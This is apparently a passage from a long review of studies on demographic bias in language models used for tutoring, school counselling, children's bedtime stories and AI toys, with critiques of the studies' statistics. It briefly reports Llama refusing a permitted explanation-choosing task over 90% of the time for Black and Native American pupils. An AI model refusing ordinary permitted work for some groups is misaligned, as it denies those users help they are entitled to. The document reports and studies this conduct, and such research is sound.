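Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, gave models only a label to describe the pupil. The 27 labels covered race, sex, disability, religion, national origin and income. In one task, the researchers showed the model explanations of a subject at three or five levels of difficulty and asked it to pick the best one for the pupil. In the other, the model wrote its own explanation, and the researchers estimated the difficulty with three readability formulas, which convert features such as sentence length into an American school grade. The main models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, all now old.

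When writing their own explanations, all three models used simpler language for disabled and low-income pupils. The choosing task sometimes gave the opposite result. GPT-4o picked harder news articles for disabled pupils than for others, and easier ones for female pupils than for male pupils. These choices are hard to interpret because many models also picked easier texts than expected for pupils described as experts. GPT-4o may have been choosing a broad overview for them, since its output described advanced students as best suited to "high-level explanations".

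Weissburg and colleagues summarise the differences with two scores. They first standardise each group's average difficulty F within its category, such as income:

Z = (F − average F in the category) / standard deviation of F in the category.

Mean Absolute Bias (MAB) is the average size of Z, ignoring its sign. Maximum Difference Bias (MDB) is the highest Z minus the lowest. MAB was highest for income, MDB was highest for income and disability, and both were lowest for sex and race.

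However, these scores don't measure how large a gap is. If a model gives three income groups explanations at average levels of 2, 3 and 4, MAB is 0.82 and MDB is 2.45. Both scores would be the same if the averages were 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, because the formula divides the gaps by the spread of the averages. High scores for income are therefore weak evidence that income changes the explanations more than race does.

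When explaining exchange rates, GPT-4o described trading apples for oranges to a low-income pupil, but assumed that a high-income pupil might be involved in international business. All the models often answered Hispanic pupils in Spanish, even though the prompt was in English. When asked to choose an explanation for a pupil, Llama refused over 90% of the time for Black and Native American pupils, compared with under 20% for every other group.

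*Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up about university students, gave four models profiles of Indian and American students that combined attributes such as income, disability and type of college. Income affected the difficulty of every model's explanations in both countries, and the gap between the most and least privileged profiles reached 2.55 school grades on readability formulas. This supports the finding on income, but the formulas measure the difficulty of the language, not of the mathematics. A proof in short sentences can be easier to follow than one in long sentences even when the mathematics is just as demanding.

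### Whole tutoring conversations

A single explanation shows little about how a tutor responds to a pupil's mistakes. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 907 maths, 500 physics and 500 chemistry questions. Five models acted as tutors: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, TutorRL 7B, DeepSeek-R1 70B (a version of Llama trained to reason) and GPT-5 mini. To save money, the researchers gave GPT-5 mini only 30% of the questions.

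A second copy of Llama 3.1 8B always played the pupil. Its instructions described a struggling, unmotivated 13- to 15-year-old who makes mistakes and often asks for the answer. The tutor's instructions were to guide the pupil without giving the answer away, and they included one of nine facts about the pupil's background: female or male; native-born or immigrant; English or another first language; and a low-income, middle-class or high-income family. Each conversation lasted up to ten turns. In the main experiment, the simulated pupil's instructions never included its background, so this fact could affect the conversation only through the tutor.

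An LLM judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, assessed every tutor turn on five measures:

| Measure | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|
| Spotting mistakes | The tutor responds to the pupil's specific mistake |
| Giving away the answer | The tutor reveals the answer or a step the pupil should have worked out |
| Breaking down steps | The tutor asks a concrete smaller question and leaves the pupil to answer it |
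| Next step | The turn ends with a specific task that makes the pupil think |
| Tone | The tutor softens its correction, for example by praising the effort first |

The researchers also counted turns, words and questions, which needed no judge.

To check the judge, three education researchers labelled 180 tutor turns from 18 conversations. They agreed closely with each other (Krippendorff's alpha from 0.81 to 1.00), and their agreement with the judge ranged from 0.79 to 1.00. Agreement was far lower among the people who rated Med-PaLM 2's answers for bias, probably in part because their questions were broader and the education researchers had refined their instructions in four workshops.

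The judge's one recurring mistake was to credit tutors for asking a question even when they answered it themselves in the same turn. Zhao and colleagues argue that this affects all groups equally and so cannot create a gap. But if a tutor answered its own questions more often for immigrants, the mistake would hide part of the difference.

### Measuring the gap

For each question, the researchers subtracted one group's score from the other's. They ranked the differences by size, ignoring the sign, then added up the ranks of the positive differences (W+) and of the negative ones (W−). The effect size is

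r = (W+ − W−) / (W+ + W−).

It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the differences balance out. Here is an invented example for the share of turns in which a tutor breaks down the steps:

| Question | English first language | Other first language | Difference | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 5 |
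| 5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | +0.3 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.6 | 6 |

W+ is 2 + 4 + 3 + 6 = 15 and W− is 1 + 5 = 6, so r = 9/21, or about 0.43. r measures how consistently the differences favour one group, not how much worse the teaching is. Adding 94 questions on which both pupils got identical scores would lower r only to 0.34 under the researchers' method for handling ties, even though the teaching would then differ on just 6 questions in 100.

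### What the tutors did differently

The next table shows the average absolute value of r across the five measures and three subjects. Zhao and colleagues treat 0.10 as large enough to matter.

| Tutor | Gender | Income | First language | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| TutorRL 7B | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
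| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| All five | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The researchers conclude that language and immigration produce larger gaps than gender and income. The three largest gaps fit this conclusion and are all in physics: 0.28 for first language and 0.22 for immigration with DeepSeek-R1, and 0.21 for first language with GPT-5 mini. But the pattern depends heavily on DeepSeek-R1. Without it, the average gap is 0.11 for both language and income, and immigration has the smallest average gap, at 0.08.

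They also conclude that more capable tutors are not fairer, since Llama had the smallest gaps. But the paper doesn't report how well each model taught overall, and a tutor that taught everyone equally badly would have no gaps. GPT-5 mini's smaller set of questions also makes its results noisier, which tends to increase the average size of r.

Some of these gaps would appear even without bias, because the averages ignore whether r is positive or negative, so random differences don't cancel out. With 500 questions and no bias, the expected size of r is about 0.04 if the two pupils' scores differ on every question, but about 0.11 if they differ on only 50. The paper doesn't report how many scores were tied, and the researchers didn't measure how large r would be by chance alone. Averages near 0.10 are therefore weak evidence of bias. Chance is a less likely explanation for a few individual results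 that are much larger, such as the 0.63 for first language when DeepSeek-R1 had to spot physics mistakes.

The published confidence intervals can't show which gaps are reliable. Zhao and colleagues describe them as bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data and should be narrower when there are more questions. But the interval is 0.398 wide for TutorRL in maths (r = −0.248, 907 questions available) and 0.395 wide for GPT-5 mini in physics (r = −0.244, 150 questions available). Throughout the tables, each interval extends 0.1 + 0.4|r| either side of r, up to a maximum of 0.28, a pattern that real resampling would not produce.

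It is also unclear which group got the worse teaching, because the detailed tables include plus and minus signs with no explanation of which group a plus favours. Giving pupils who speak another language at home extra help with breaking down steps would count as a gap, and so would neglecting them.

### Training a model to teach

TutorRL is a version of Qwen2.5 7B trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for good tutoring. Comparing the two models gives some indication of how this training affects bias. After the training, the average gaps for income and immigration fell by nearly half, but the gap for first language rose from 0.09 to 0.15 and grew in all three subjects.

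The effect also varied by measure. Gaps in tone shrank in physics and chemistry. Gaps in spotting mistakes grew in maths and physics but fell from 0.24 to 0.13 in chemistry. Zhao and colleagues conclude that training for teaching redistributes bias without removing it. That fairly describes these two models, though the average gap fell slightly, from 0.11 to 0.10, and some of the changes may be noise. Training that rewards good teaching on average does not directly reward teaching every group equally well.

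### Names and conflicting information

When the tutor received only a name, the gaps were again largest in physics. Llama, the least biased tutor with explicit labels, had an average gap of 0.21 in physics when the names differed in both gender and ethnicity. But the test used only one name for each combination of gender and ethnicity (Michael, Jessica, Wei and Ji-Yoon), so a reaction to a single name could explain the gap, as with Greg Baker in the pain audit.

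A third experiment gave the tutor and the simulated pupil separate instructions about the pupil's gender, which sometimes conflicted. This can separate two effects: the tutor may teach girls differently, and the model playing the pupil may write differently when its instructions describe a girl. Suppose a tutor breaks down the steps in these shares of its turns:

| | Tutor's instructions: male pupil | Tutor's instructions: female pupil |
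|---|---|---|
| **Pupil's instructions: male** | 60% | 70% |
| **Pupil's instructions: female** | 56% | 66% |

Changing the tutor's instructions from male to female adds 10 percentage points in both rows, and the same change to the pupil's instructions subtracts 4 in both columns. The tutor's instructions therefore have the larger effect.

Zhao and colleagues compare the gap between the two matching conversations with the gap between the two conflicting ones, rather than reporting the two effects separately. The conflicting gap was larger in 11 of 15 combinations of tutor and subject, which they take as evidence that the tutor is a major source of bias. In the example, the matching gap is 66 − 60 = 6 points and the conflicting gap is 70 − 56 = 14. But the gaps would still be 6 and 14 if the tutor's instructions took away 4 points and the pupil's added 10. A larger conflicting gap suggests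 that the two effects work in opposite directions, but it does not show which is bigger. The main experiment is better evidence about tutors, because only the tutors received the label.

### How realistic are simulated pupils?

Using the same simulated pupil throughout makes the comparison better controlled, and Zhao and colleagues point out that it spares real children from potentially harmful teaching. But a simulated pupil's mistakes may not resemble those of real children. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared simulated pupils with real ones in about 2,000 online maths tutoring sessions. At each turn, a model used the conversation so far to generate what the pupil might say next.

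When the real pupil had made a mistake, models that were only given instructions to imitate the pupil made the same mistake about 1% to 3% of the time. One set of instructions came, with minimal changes, from the team that built TutorRL, which also used simulated pupils in training. The models gave correct answers too often and wrote too much. One method averaged 11 words per reply, while real pupils averaged four. Small models trained on real conversations came closer to the pupils' style but matched at most 8% of their mistakes. No model could predict every mistake, since the same pupil might make a different one on another day.

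Real pupils also differ in ways that EduFair-Bench leaves out. A recent immigrant may write short or unusual sentences, and a tutor might mistake weak English for weak maths. A test cannot detect this mistake if its simulated pupils write the same way whatever label they are given.

### Advice on courses and careers

Schools could also use models to help decide which courses or universities suit a pupil. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) collected 243,000 answers from six models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini Flash 3.5. Each model played a school counsellor, read a vignette about a pupil and chose one of four answers, for example on whether the pupil should go straight to work or to a good university. The researchers compared the answers for pupils described with one of 14 labels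 for race and gender, social class or immigration background with the answers for "a student".

Income made the clearest difference. When the vignette contained little besides the label, the models rated the future careers of low-income pupils 0.59 points below those of an unlabelled pupil on a four-point scale, and those of affluent pupils 0.39 points above. For university advice, low-income pupils were 0.42 points below the unlabelled pupil and affluent pupils were 0.47 points above.

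More information about the pupil reduced these differences. Across all labels, the average difference was 0.19 points with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete figures such as grades and attendance. For social class labels, it fell from 0.31 with almost no information to 0.08 with average grades. A pupil with average grades can be rated higher or lower, so this fall is unlikely to result only from ratings reaching the end of the scale. Adamczyk and colleagues suggest that models use demographic associations to fill in missing information about a pupil.

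Information about pupils' grades did not remove the bias in every model. DeepSeek Reasoner still rated labelled pupils 0.29 points above unlabelled ones when told that they had average grades. GPT-5.2 had the smallest differences overall, and only the one for working-class pupils was statistically significant. But these are averages over six kinds of decision, so opposite differences could cancel out. Grok 4.1 Fast favoured affluent pupils most strongly.

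Some of the difference between labelled pupils and "a student" may come from adding any label at all, as in the first pain audit. When vignettes described pupils in vague, negative terms, the models rated nearly every labelled group above the unlabelled pupil. Comparing affluent with low-income pupils avoids this problem because both groups are labelled.

Results on other school tasks are mixed. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, used AI assistants built for teachers to plan responses to pupils' behaviour. According to Privacy International's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans*, the assistants suggested calming strategies for pupils with typically white names and "immediate" responses for those with typically Black names. The companies that make the assistants said they could not reproduce the result.

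Tests of maths marking have found less evidence of bias. Marking a maths answer leaves less room for assumptions about a pupil than planning the pupil's future does. In *Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments*, the tutoring charity UPchieve reports no statistically significant racial bias in scores, but warns that models were unreliable in other ways. In *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring*, researchers rewrote pupils' answers in standard English and found that small changes in dialect did not affect GPT's scores.

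### Adapting to a pupil or to a stereotype

Adaptation can go wrong in feedback on essays. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) gave four older models 600 real persuasive essays by American pupils aged about 13 or 14. The models commented on each essay several times and were given a different fact about the writer each time.

When the writer was described as still learning English, the models commented more on spelling and grammar and less on evidence and argument. They responded to Hispanic writers in much the same way, although nothing had suggested that these pupils were learning English. Black writers got more praise and less criticism than white writers, and more encouragement to write about personal experience. The models used the word "love" more often with girls. Giving only a name had smaller and less consistent effects.

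Tan and colleagues measured each shift by counting how often the 20 words most typical of the feedback for a label appeared. For English learners, these words rose from 4.9% to 8.7% of the words counted. Some increase was inevitable, because the researchers chose words that were more common in that feedback. The drop in comments on evidence and argument is more worrying, because pupils need those comments to improve their essays.

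Help with grammar can be good teaching, but the model already had the essay, which showed the pupil's mistakes. If the verbs are wrong, the pupil needs to know, whatever their first language. A label is useful only when it adds information that the pupil's work does not show. For example, a pupil's first language might be a reason to explain an idiom in the question. Race gives no such reason, and "learning disability" is too vague to show what kind of help a pupil needs.

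It also matters whether the tutor adds help or removes difficulty. A physics tutor can explain an unfamiliar English word and still ask why the sand grains fall. If the tutor drops the question because the pupil is an immigrant, the pupil loses the chance to work out the answer. Praise that replaces criticism can do similar harm. EduFair-Bench's measure of tone would not detect this, because it gives higher scores to softened corrections.

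Familiar examples are harder to judge because, as Weissburg and colleagues note, pupils, especially from marginalised groups, tend to do better with teachers they can relate to. A pupil who likes football may enjoy a probability problem about penalties. But GPT-4o explained plumbing to a Christian pupil as a way of looking after God's gifts, which assumes an interest the pupil had not expressed and distracts from how plumbing works. A tutor can ask pupils what interests them, and can learn more about what they understand from a wrong answer or a half-finished calculation than from their background.

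None of these studies measured whether the differences affect what real pupils learn. A trial could measure this without deliberately giving anyone biased teaching. If a school's tutor already receives information about pupils' backgrounds, researchers could withhold it from the tutor for a randomly chosen half of the pupils, still provide their grades and past work, and compare how much each group learns over a term.

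## Bedtime stories for daughters and sons

A parent who asks a chatbot for a bedtime story may tell it only the child's sex, whereas a tutor can learn about a pupil from the pupil's work. "Write a story for my daughter" doesn't reveal what she likes, so the model has to choose the hero, the problem and the ending. One story about a girl who comforts a lost owl is fine, but it is a representational harm if the model repeatedly gives daughters stories like that and gives sons stories about dragons. Finding such a pattern takes thousands of stories.

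### Counting words in 62,873 stories

In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) had 16 models write English stories of 100 to 200 words. Each prompt specified the storyteller (one of 12, such as a mother, an uncle or a teacher), the family's country of origin (one of 35) and whether the child was a daughter or a son. The researchers planned five stories from each model for each combination, or 67,200 in total, and had 62,873 after discarding refusals and failed outputs. The models included GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several small open models. Stronger models have since appeared.

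Psychologists call acting, deciding and achieving "agency", and caring, cooperating and belonging "communion". Gender stereotypes associate agency with men and communion with women. A program counted how often words from published dictionaries of agency and communion appeared in the stories. It also matched word beginnings, so an entry such as "achiev" would cover "achieved" and "achievement", and it skipped negated words. The count includes words about every character, so a bold fox raises the agency score of a story about a timid girl.

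The table shows the main results, along with narrower categories from other dictionaries.

| Type of word | Per 1,000 words, daughters | Per 1,000 words, sons | Change for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% |
| Assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% |
| Ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% |
| Sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% |
| Morality | 30.67 | 31.20 | +1.7% |
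| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% |
| Career | 0.017 | 0.037 | +112.4% |

The career figure looks dramatic but means little, because the program found only 320 career words in all the stories.

The percentages come from log-rate ratios. A log-rate ratio is the natural logarithm of the rate in sons' stories divided by the rate in daughters' stories, and it is 0 when the two rates are equal. After adjustment for model, country and storyteller, it was 0.082 for agency and −0.069 for communion. The conversion works like this:

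- agency: e^0.082 = 1.085, or 8.5% more
- communion: e^−0.069 = 0.933, or 6.7% less
- agency relative to communion: e^(0.082 + 0.069) = e^0.151 = 1.163, or 16.3% more

Daughters' stories had about 65 agency (achieving) words for every 100 communion (caring) words, and sons' stories had about 76.

The difference in a single story is tiny. Stories averaged about 186 words, with about 6.0 agency words and 9.2 communion words in a daughter's story and 6.5 and 8.6 in a son's. If the counts varied from story to story like independent random events, someone who knew both counts for one story could guess the child's sex correctly about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A boy who hears one story a night would hear about one extra agency word every two nights, and over a year he would hear roughly 185 more agency words and 230 fewer communion words than a girl who also hears one a night.

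The difference is small but consistent. Stories for sons leaned more towards agency than stories for daughters in all 15 models that produced enough usable stories, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. It also appeared in all five repeats for each of these models. When the researchers pooled the models, stories for sons had more agency words and fewer communion words for all 35 countries and all 12 storytellers.

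The gap between stories for sons and daughters was much larger in some models than the average. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the most recent models tested, the ratio of agency to communion words was about 49% higher for sons, while in Mistral 7B it was under 3% higher. Models also reached similar ratios in different ways. GPT-4.1 did so mostly by using fewer communion words for sons, and Gemma 3 12B mostly by using more agency words.

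### What human readers noticed

A word count can miss what happens in a story. A girl who crosses a river at night to fetch a doctor shows agency, even if the text never calls her brave or determined. To check the counts, three people read 50 pairs of stories that differed only in the child's sex. For each pair, they judged which story put more emphasis on agency, warmth, ability, work and family.

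The readers agreed well, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.76 and 0.80 on every measure except work, where few pairs could be compared. However, all three were native Sinhala speakers aged 18 to 25 with engineering backgrounds, so parents elsewhere might read the stories differently.

The readers' scores matched the word counts for communion fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67. The correlation was only 0.25 for agency, 0.12 for family and 0.04 for ability, and all three confidence intervals included zero. The 8.5% rise in agency words is therefore good evidence of a difference in vocabulary, but weak evidence that heroes in sons' stories do more. The fall in communion words is better evidence of a difference readers would recognise. The paper does not report whether the readers saw more agency in the sons' stories overall.

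An LLM judge, which the paper calls GPT Astra-6, scored the same pairs but was not a good substitute for the readers. Its chance-corrected agreement with them was between 0.18 and 0.36.

### Swapping the child's sex inside a model

Muthukumarana and colleagues also looked for the source of the difference inside one small model, Llama 3.2 3B. The model processes a prompt in 28 successive stages, called blocks, each of which produces a list of numbers for every token. They trained a classifier to tell from these numbers whether the prompt mentioned a daughter or a son. On prompts about countries not seen in training, the classifier was right at least 99.75% of the time at each of the three blocks they tested. This is unsurprising, because the prompt states the child's sex.

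To test whether the model uses those particular numbers when it writes, the researchers took a prompt about a son and replaced the numbers for its last token, at one block, with those from the matching prompt about a daughter. They also made the reverse swap. As a control, they changed the numbers by the same amount in a random direction. If the swapped numbers controlled the stereotype, a son's story should have gained communion words and lost agency words.

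The swap did not measurably carry over. None of the 12 comparisons, which covered three blocks, two types of word and both directions of swap, came close to statistical significance. Without any swap, the model used 4.8 more agency words and 9.0 fewer communion words per 1,000 for sons than for daughters. A lack of data doesn't fully explain the null result, because the confidence intervals suggest that the swap carried over at most about half of the agency gap and a fifth of the communion gap.

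One likely reason is that the swap changed only the last token. The word for the child's sex was still in the prompt, and a language model draws on earlier tokens each time it writes a new word. The information could also be spread over several blocks.

Only the word for the child's sex changed between prompts, so that word caused the average difference between the stories. The swap shows that the effect does not depend mainly on any one of the three places tested. Neither experiment shows how the model learned the association. Human fairy tales are a plausible source, because earlier research found that their male and female characters experience different events, but post-training may also play a part.

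The experiment also shows auditors that being able to read a user's sex from a model's internal states does not prove that those states bias its answers.

### Culture and language

Parents may mention their background as well as the child's sex. For *Biased Tales*, Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) collected 5,531 English stories from GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral. Some prompts gave only the parent's role and the child's sex, and others added a nationality, ethnicity or religion.

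Words describing the hero's appearance were 55% more common, in relative terms, when the child was a girl. Physical traits made up 12.7% of all traits in the collection, so their share could have been about 10% for boys and 15.5% for girls.

The family's ethnic background changed the stories much more than the child's sex did. A classifier given the stories identified the family's ethnicity from six options 85% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. It identified whether the request was for a daughter, a son or a "child" 58% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The researchers had removed words such as "girl" and "boy", but names may still have helped the classifier.

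The settings help to explain why ethnicity was so easy to guess. The models set 76% of the stories for Middle Eastern families in a desert, though many Middle Eastern children live in cities rather than deserts. They set 74% of the stories for white families in a magical place and 99% of those for parents from Tajikistan in mountains. A child who hears about mountains every night gets less variety than one whose stories can happen anywhere, even if a parent who mentions Tajikistan may well want mountains, which cover most of the country. The results for religion are less reliable, because the figures for Christian, Hindu and Muslim families in the table of settings are identical to those for parents, fathers and mothers, which looks like a copying error.

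*BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to eight languages and about 350,000 stories for six-year-olds. Three small open models wrote the stories (Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B), and another language model extracted the hero's traits. Two people checked a sample of these traits and found at least partial support in the text for about 86% of them.

Both larger models used more words about caring and relationships in stories for girls than in stories for boys, in every language tested. Other patterns depended on the language. Llama-3.1-8B associated boys with agency most strongly in Japanese and Spanish, and its overall pattern in English had little in common with its pattern in several other languages. Qwen was more consistent across languages, so an English test would be a much better guide to Qwen's stories in Arabic than to Llama's.

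The smallest model's stories showed almost no difference between boys and girls because they were too generic to differ much. A low bias score can result from poor writing, so it is not by itself evidence of fairness.

Parents who wrote in Swahili would often have received a story they couldn't use because it was in the wrong language, a more immediate problem for them than its choice of adjectives. Only 49% of the outputs were recognisably in Swahili, compared with at least 95% in each of the other languages. Ouyang and colleagues write that the larger models maintained high quality across languages, but in their own figures Llama-3.1-8B produced Swahili only 31% of the time.

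### Stories that leave the sex open

A parent could avoid the daughter-son difference by not mentioning the child's sex, but the model would still have to choose a hero. Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, asked five models for simple children's stories without specifying any character, and counted the gendered names and other words. In stories from four of the models, including GPT-4o, 69% to 73% of these words were male. The smallest model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, used male and female words about equally.

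When the hero is an animal, a model can also call it "it". In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) gave six models the opening of a story in which a bear, cat or other animal says it must go to a river, farm, kitchen or store. The models wrote 23,800 continuations of up to three sentences each. The researchers compared the pronouns used for the animal with those from an earlier survey, in which 1,327 people had completed nearly the same story.

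| Who continued the story | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, all four settings | 40.6% | 2.2% | 57.2% |
| Models, river only | 31.6% | 2.8% | 65.6% |
| People, river only | 39.8% | 13.4% | 46.7% |

Finkley and colleagues report that the models were six times less likely than people to create a female animal. People saw only the river version, so it is fairer to compare them with the models' river stories, where the difference is about fivefold. In those stories the models also used "he" less often than people did, because they used more neutral wording. But this wording replaced a much larger share of "she" than of "he", so 92% of the animals with a gender were male, compared with 75% in the people's stories.

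The models varied widely. The most neutral, OLMo 3, avoided gender in 85% of its stories. GPT-5.1 made the animal male in 65% of its stories, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4o. The researchers suspect that developers trained some models to prefer neutral language, but they did not test this.

They argue that neutrality can erase female characters. This convincingly describes the pronouns, but it may not describe what children take from the stories. A girl may imagine an animal called "it" as a girl, and nobody asked readers how they pictured the animals. The figures show that removing gender from a request or a story does not produce equal numbers of heroines and heroes.

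### Short bias tests and long stories

Standard bias tests often look at only one word, which takes much less work than generating and analysing thousands of stories. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) examined whether a one-word test could stand in for an analysis of stories. They gave models the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and measured how likely the next word was to be male or female. They then asked the same models for bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do that job, using 40 jobs, half of them held mostly by men and half mostly by women.

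For both tasks, they calculated three scores:

- neutrality: the average size of the gap between male and female, whichever is ahead
- skew: the average lead of male over female
- stereotype: the average lead of the sex that usually does the job

Suppose a model writes about girls in 90% of its stories about nurses and about boys in 90% of its stories about engineers. Its neutrality and stereotype scores are both 0.8, but its skew is 0 because the imbalance toward girls in one set of stories cancels the imbalance toward boys in the other. A single score can therefore hide a strong stereotype.

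Lum and colleagues checked whether models that did well on the short test also wrote the least biased stories. They used rank correlations, which are 1 if two tests rank the models in the same order and −1 if they rank them in reverse order. For bedtime stories, the correlation was −0.07 for neutrality, 0.57 for skew and 0.36 for stereotype. The average over all nine comparisons, which also covered English exercises and descriptions of imaginary product users, was 0.12.

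This comparison used only seven models, all versions of Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM that are now obsolete. With so few models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The study gives developers no good reason to rely on the short test, but it does not prove the test is useless.

Results on the three longer tasks also did not predict one another, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18, though this finding too is based on a small number of models. Even so, a good result on bedtime stories is poor evidence that a model will be fair in a language lesson, so a developer would need to test each use separately.

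### Do such stories affect children?

None of these studies involved children, so they cannot show how the stories affect them. The closest evidence comes from stories that people wrote. Block, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *Exposure to stereotype-relevant stories shapes children's implicit gender stereotypes*, studied 336 children aged 6 to 11 at a science centre. A researcher read each child two short stories. In one version, boys liked maths and girls liked reading, and both grew up to have careers to match. Another version reversed the roles, and a third was about swimming and tennis.

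The children then sorted pictures of boys and girls and words about maths and reading as quickly as they could. A child who sorts faster when "boy" shares a button with "maths" shows an automatic association between the two. This association was stronger after the stereotyped stories than after either the sports stories or the reversed stories. The stories had no statistically significant effect on how strongly children associated maths with themselves.

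A few minutes of storytelling can shift a child's associations, at least briefly. But the researchers measured the effect straight after the stories. They also recruited the sports-story group later instead of assigning children to it at random. And a quicker reaction doesn't show that a girl will choose different lessons or a different job.

The stories were also far more direct than most of those in *Once Upon a Bias*. The stereotype is more obvious in a story about a boy who loves maths and becomes a maths professor than in half an extra agency word. Such small differences might add up over hundreds of stories, or children might not notice them among everything else they hear from parents, friends and television.

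The effect of a chatbot's story also depends on what it replaces. Finkley and colleagues cite research that found female human characters became more common in children's books during the twentieth century, but female animals did not. Muthukumarana and colleagues did not compare their stories with human-written ones, so it is unclear whether a girl would hear fewer stereotypes if her parents read her a book instead.

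## AI toys and chatbots that children talk to

Children who talk to an AI toy hear its answers at once, often with no adult in the room, whereas a parent who asks a chatbot for a bedtime story can read it first. In December 2025, NBC News tested AI toys, including Miiloo, a cheap plush toy that ranked high in Amazon's search results. According to extracts in Raicu's essay *Bunnies that Switch Voices, Sunflowers that Claim to Be Cacti*, when testers asked whether Taiwan is a country, Miiloo repeatedly lowered its voice and answered "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. That is an established fact", or something close to it. The Hastings Center's *AI Toy Story* recounts that when asked why China's president, Xi Jinping, looks like Winnie the Pooh, the toy called the remark "extremely inappropriate".

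These answers are biased in the wider sense that includes political slant, although Miiloo may well give them to every child. The status of Taiwan is disputed, so a fairer reply would say that people disagree about it. Miiloo's reply could also do representational harm, because a child from a Taiwanese family would hear a toy she trusts dismiss what her parents may have told her about where they come from.

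### How a toy acquires its politics

In most voice toys, speech recognition software turns the child's words into text, and a language model on a company's computers writes a reply, following instructions from the toy maker. Filters may check the question, the reply or both before the toy reads the reply aloud. Political assumptions can enter through the model, the instructions or the filters.

Toy makers seldom build their own models, and a company that rents one also gets whatever the model learned in training. *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, from the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), reports that AI toys for children aged 3 to 12 run largely on the same technology as adult chatbots. According to the Hastings Center, some Chinese toys run on the Chinese model DeepSeek, including BubblePal, a small device that makes a child's soft toy talk.

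More detailed evidence comes from a different toy, a talking cat called Talking Tom sold in China. China Media Project, a research group, received records of hundreds of questions the manufacturer's testers had asked the toy. The toy's model is probably based on one that its developer appears to have filed with China's internet regulator in 2023. To pass, a model must meet standards that prioritize "core socialist values". The manufacturer still ran its own political tests and seems to have adjusted the model in response.

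| Subject of the tester's question | What the records show | Where the control probably acted |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping as an autocrat | A reply praising Xi in official language | The model or its instructions |
| Taiwanese separatists | The model wrote a reply, but the toy did not speak it | A filter on the reply |
| Disputed islands, the war in Ukraine | No reply, and a code saying the question had not been reviewed | A filter on the question |
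| The Tiananmen incident | No reply | Unclear |

China Media Project suggests that the unreviewed questions contained sensitive keywords. The rest of the last column is an inference from the records, which suggest that the toy had more than one layer of control. A manufacturer could therefore replace the model and still have a toy that avoids the same subjects.

Talking Tom does not show which part of the system produced Miiloo's answers. A tester could narrow this down by putting the same questions directly to the model that Miiloo uses. If the model gave the same reply, it could have produced Miiloo's answer without anything added by the toy maker. If the model gave a neutral reply, the toy maker's instructions or filters would be the more likely cause.

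Models from other countries have default values too. A toy running on one of the OpenAI models that Tao and colleagues tested could pass on values typical of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and an American parent might not notice anything odd.

### What a few questions can establish

One recorded answer proves that a toy can give that answer, which may be enough for a parent to choose another toy, but it does not show how often the toy gives it. The NBC passages that Raicu quotes use the words "at times" and "repeatedly", which could describe three answers in twenty or fifteen in twenty.

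Small tests are also a poor way to rank toys. Suppose a journalist asks two toys about Taiwan five times each, and one gives the Chinese government's position four times and the other once. If both toys were equally likely to give that position, a split at least this uneven would occur about 21% of the time by Fisher's exact test.

The journalists also picked a question that was likely to expose political control. Few six-year-olds ask about the status of Taiwan, so the result is weak evidence of how the toy answers in ordinary play. And a toy's answers can change after the test. When PIRG reported in 2025 that a teddy bear would discuss unsuitable subjects, its maker withdrew it, then put it back on sale a week later after what the company described as a rigorous review.

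### Toy tests in 2026

NBC tested toys again in November 2026. According to Tangermann (2026), in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*, the results mostly concerned other dangers, such as a plush cat that described massacres, but some toys switched from English to Mandarin without warning, which leaves a child who speaks only English without a usable answer. This product fault would be bias only if it affected some children more often than others, for instance because the software misidentified certain accents as another language. Tangermann does not compare how often it happened to different children.

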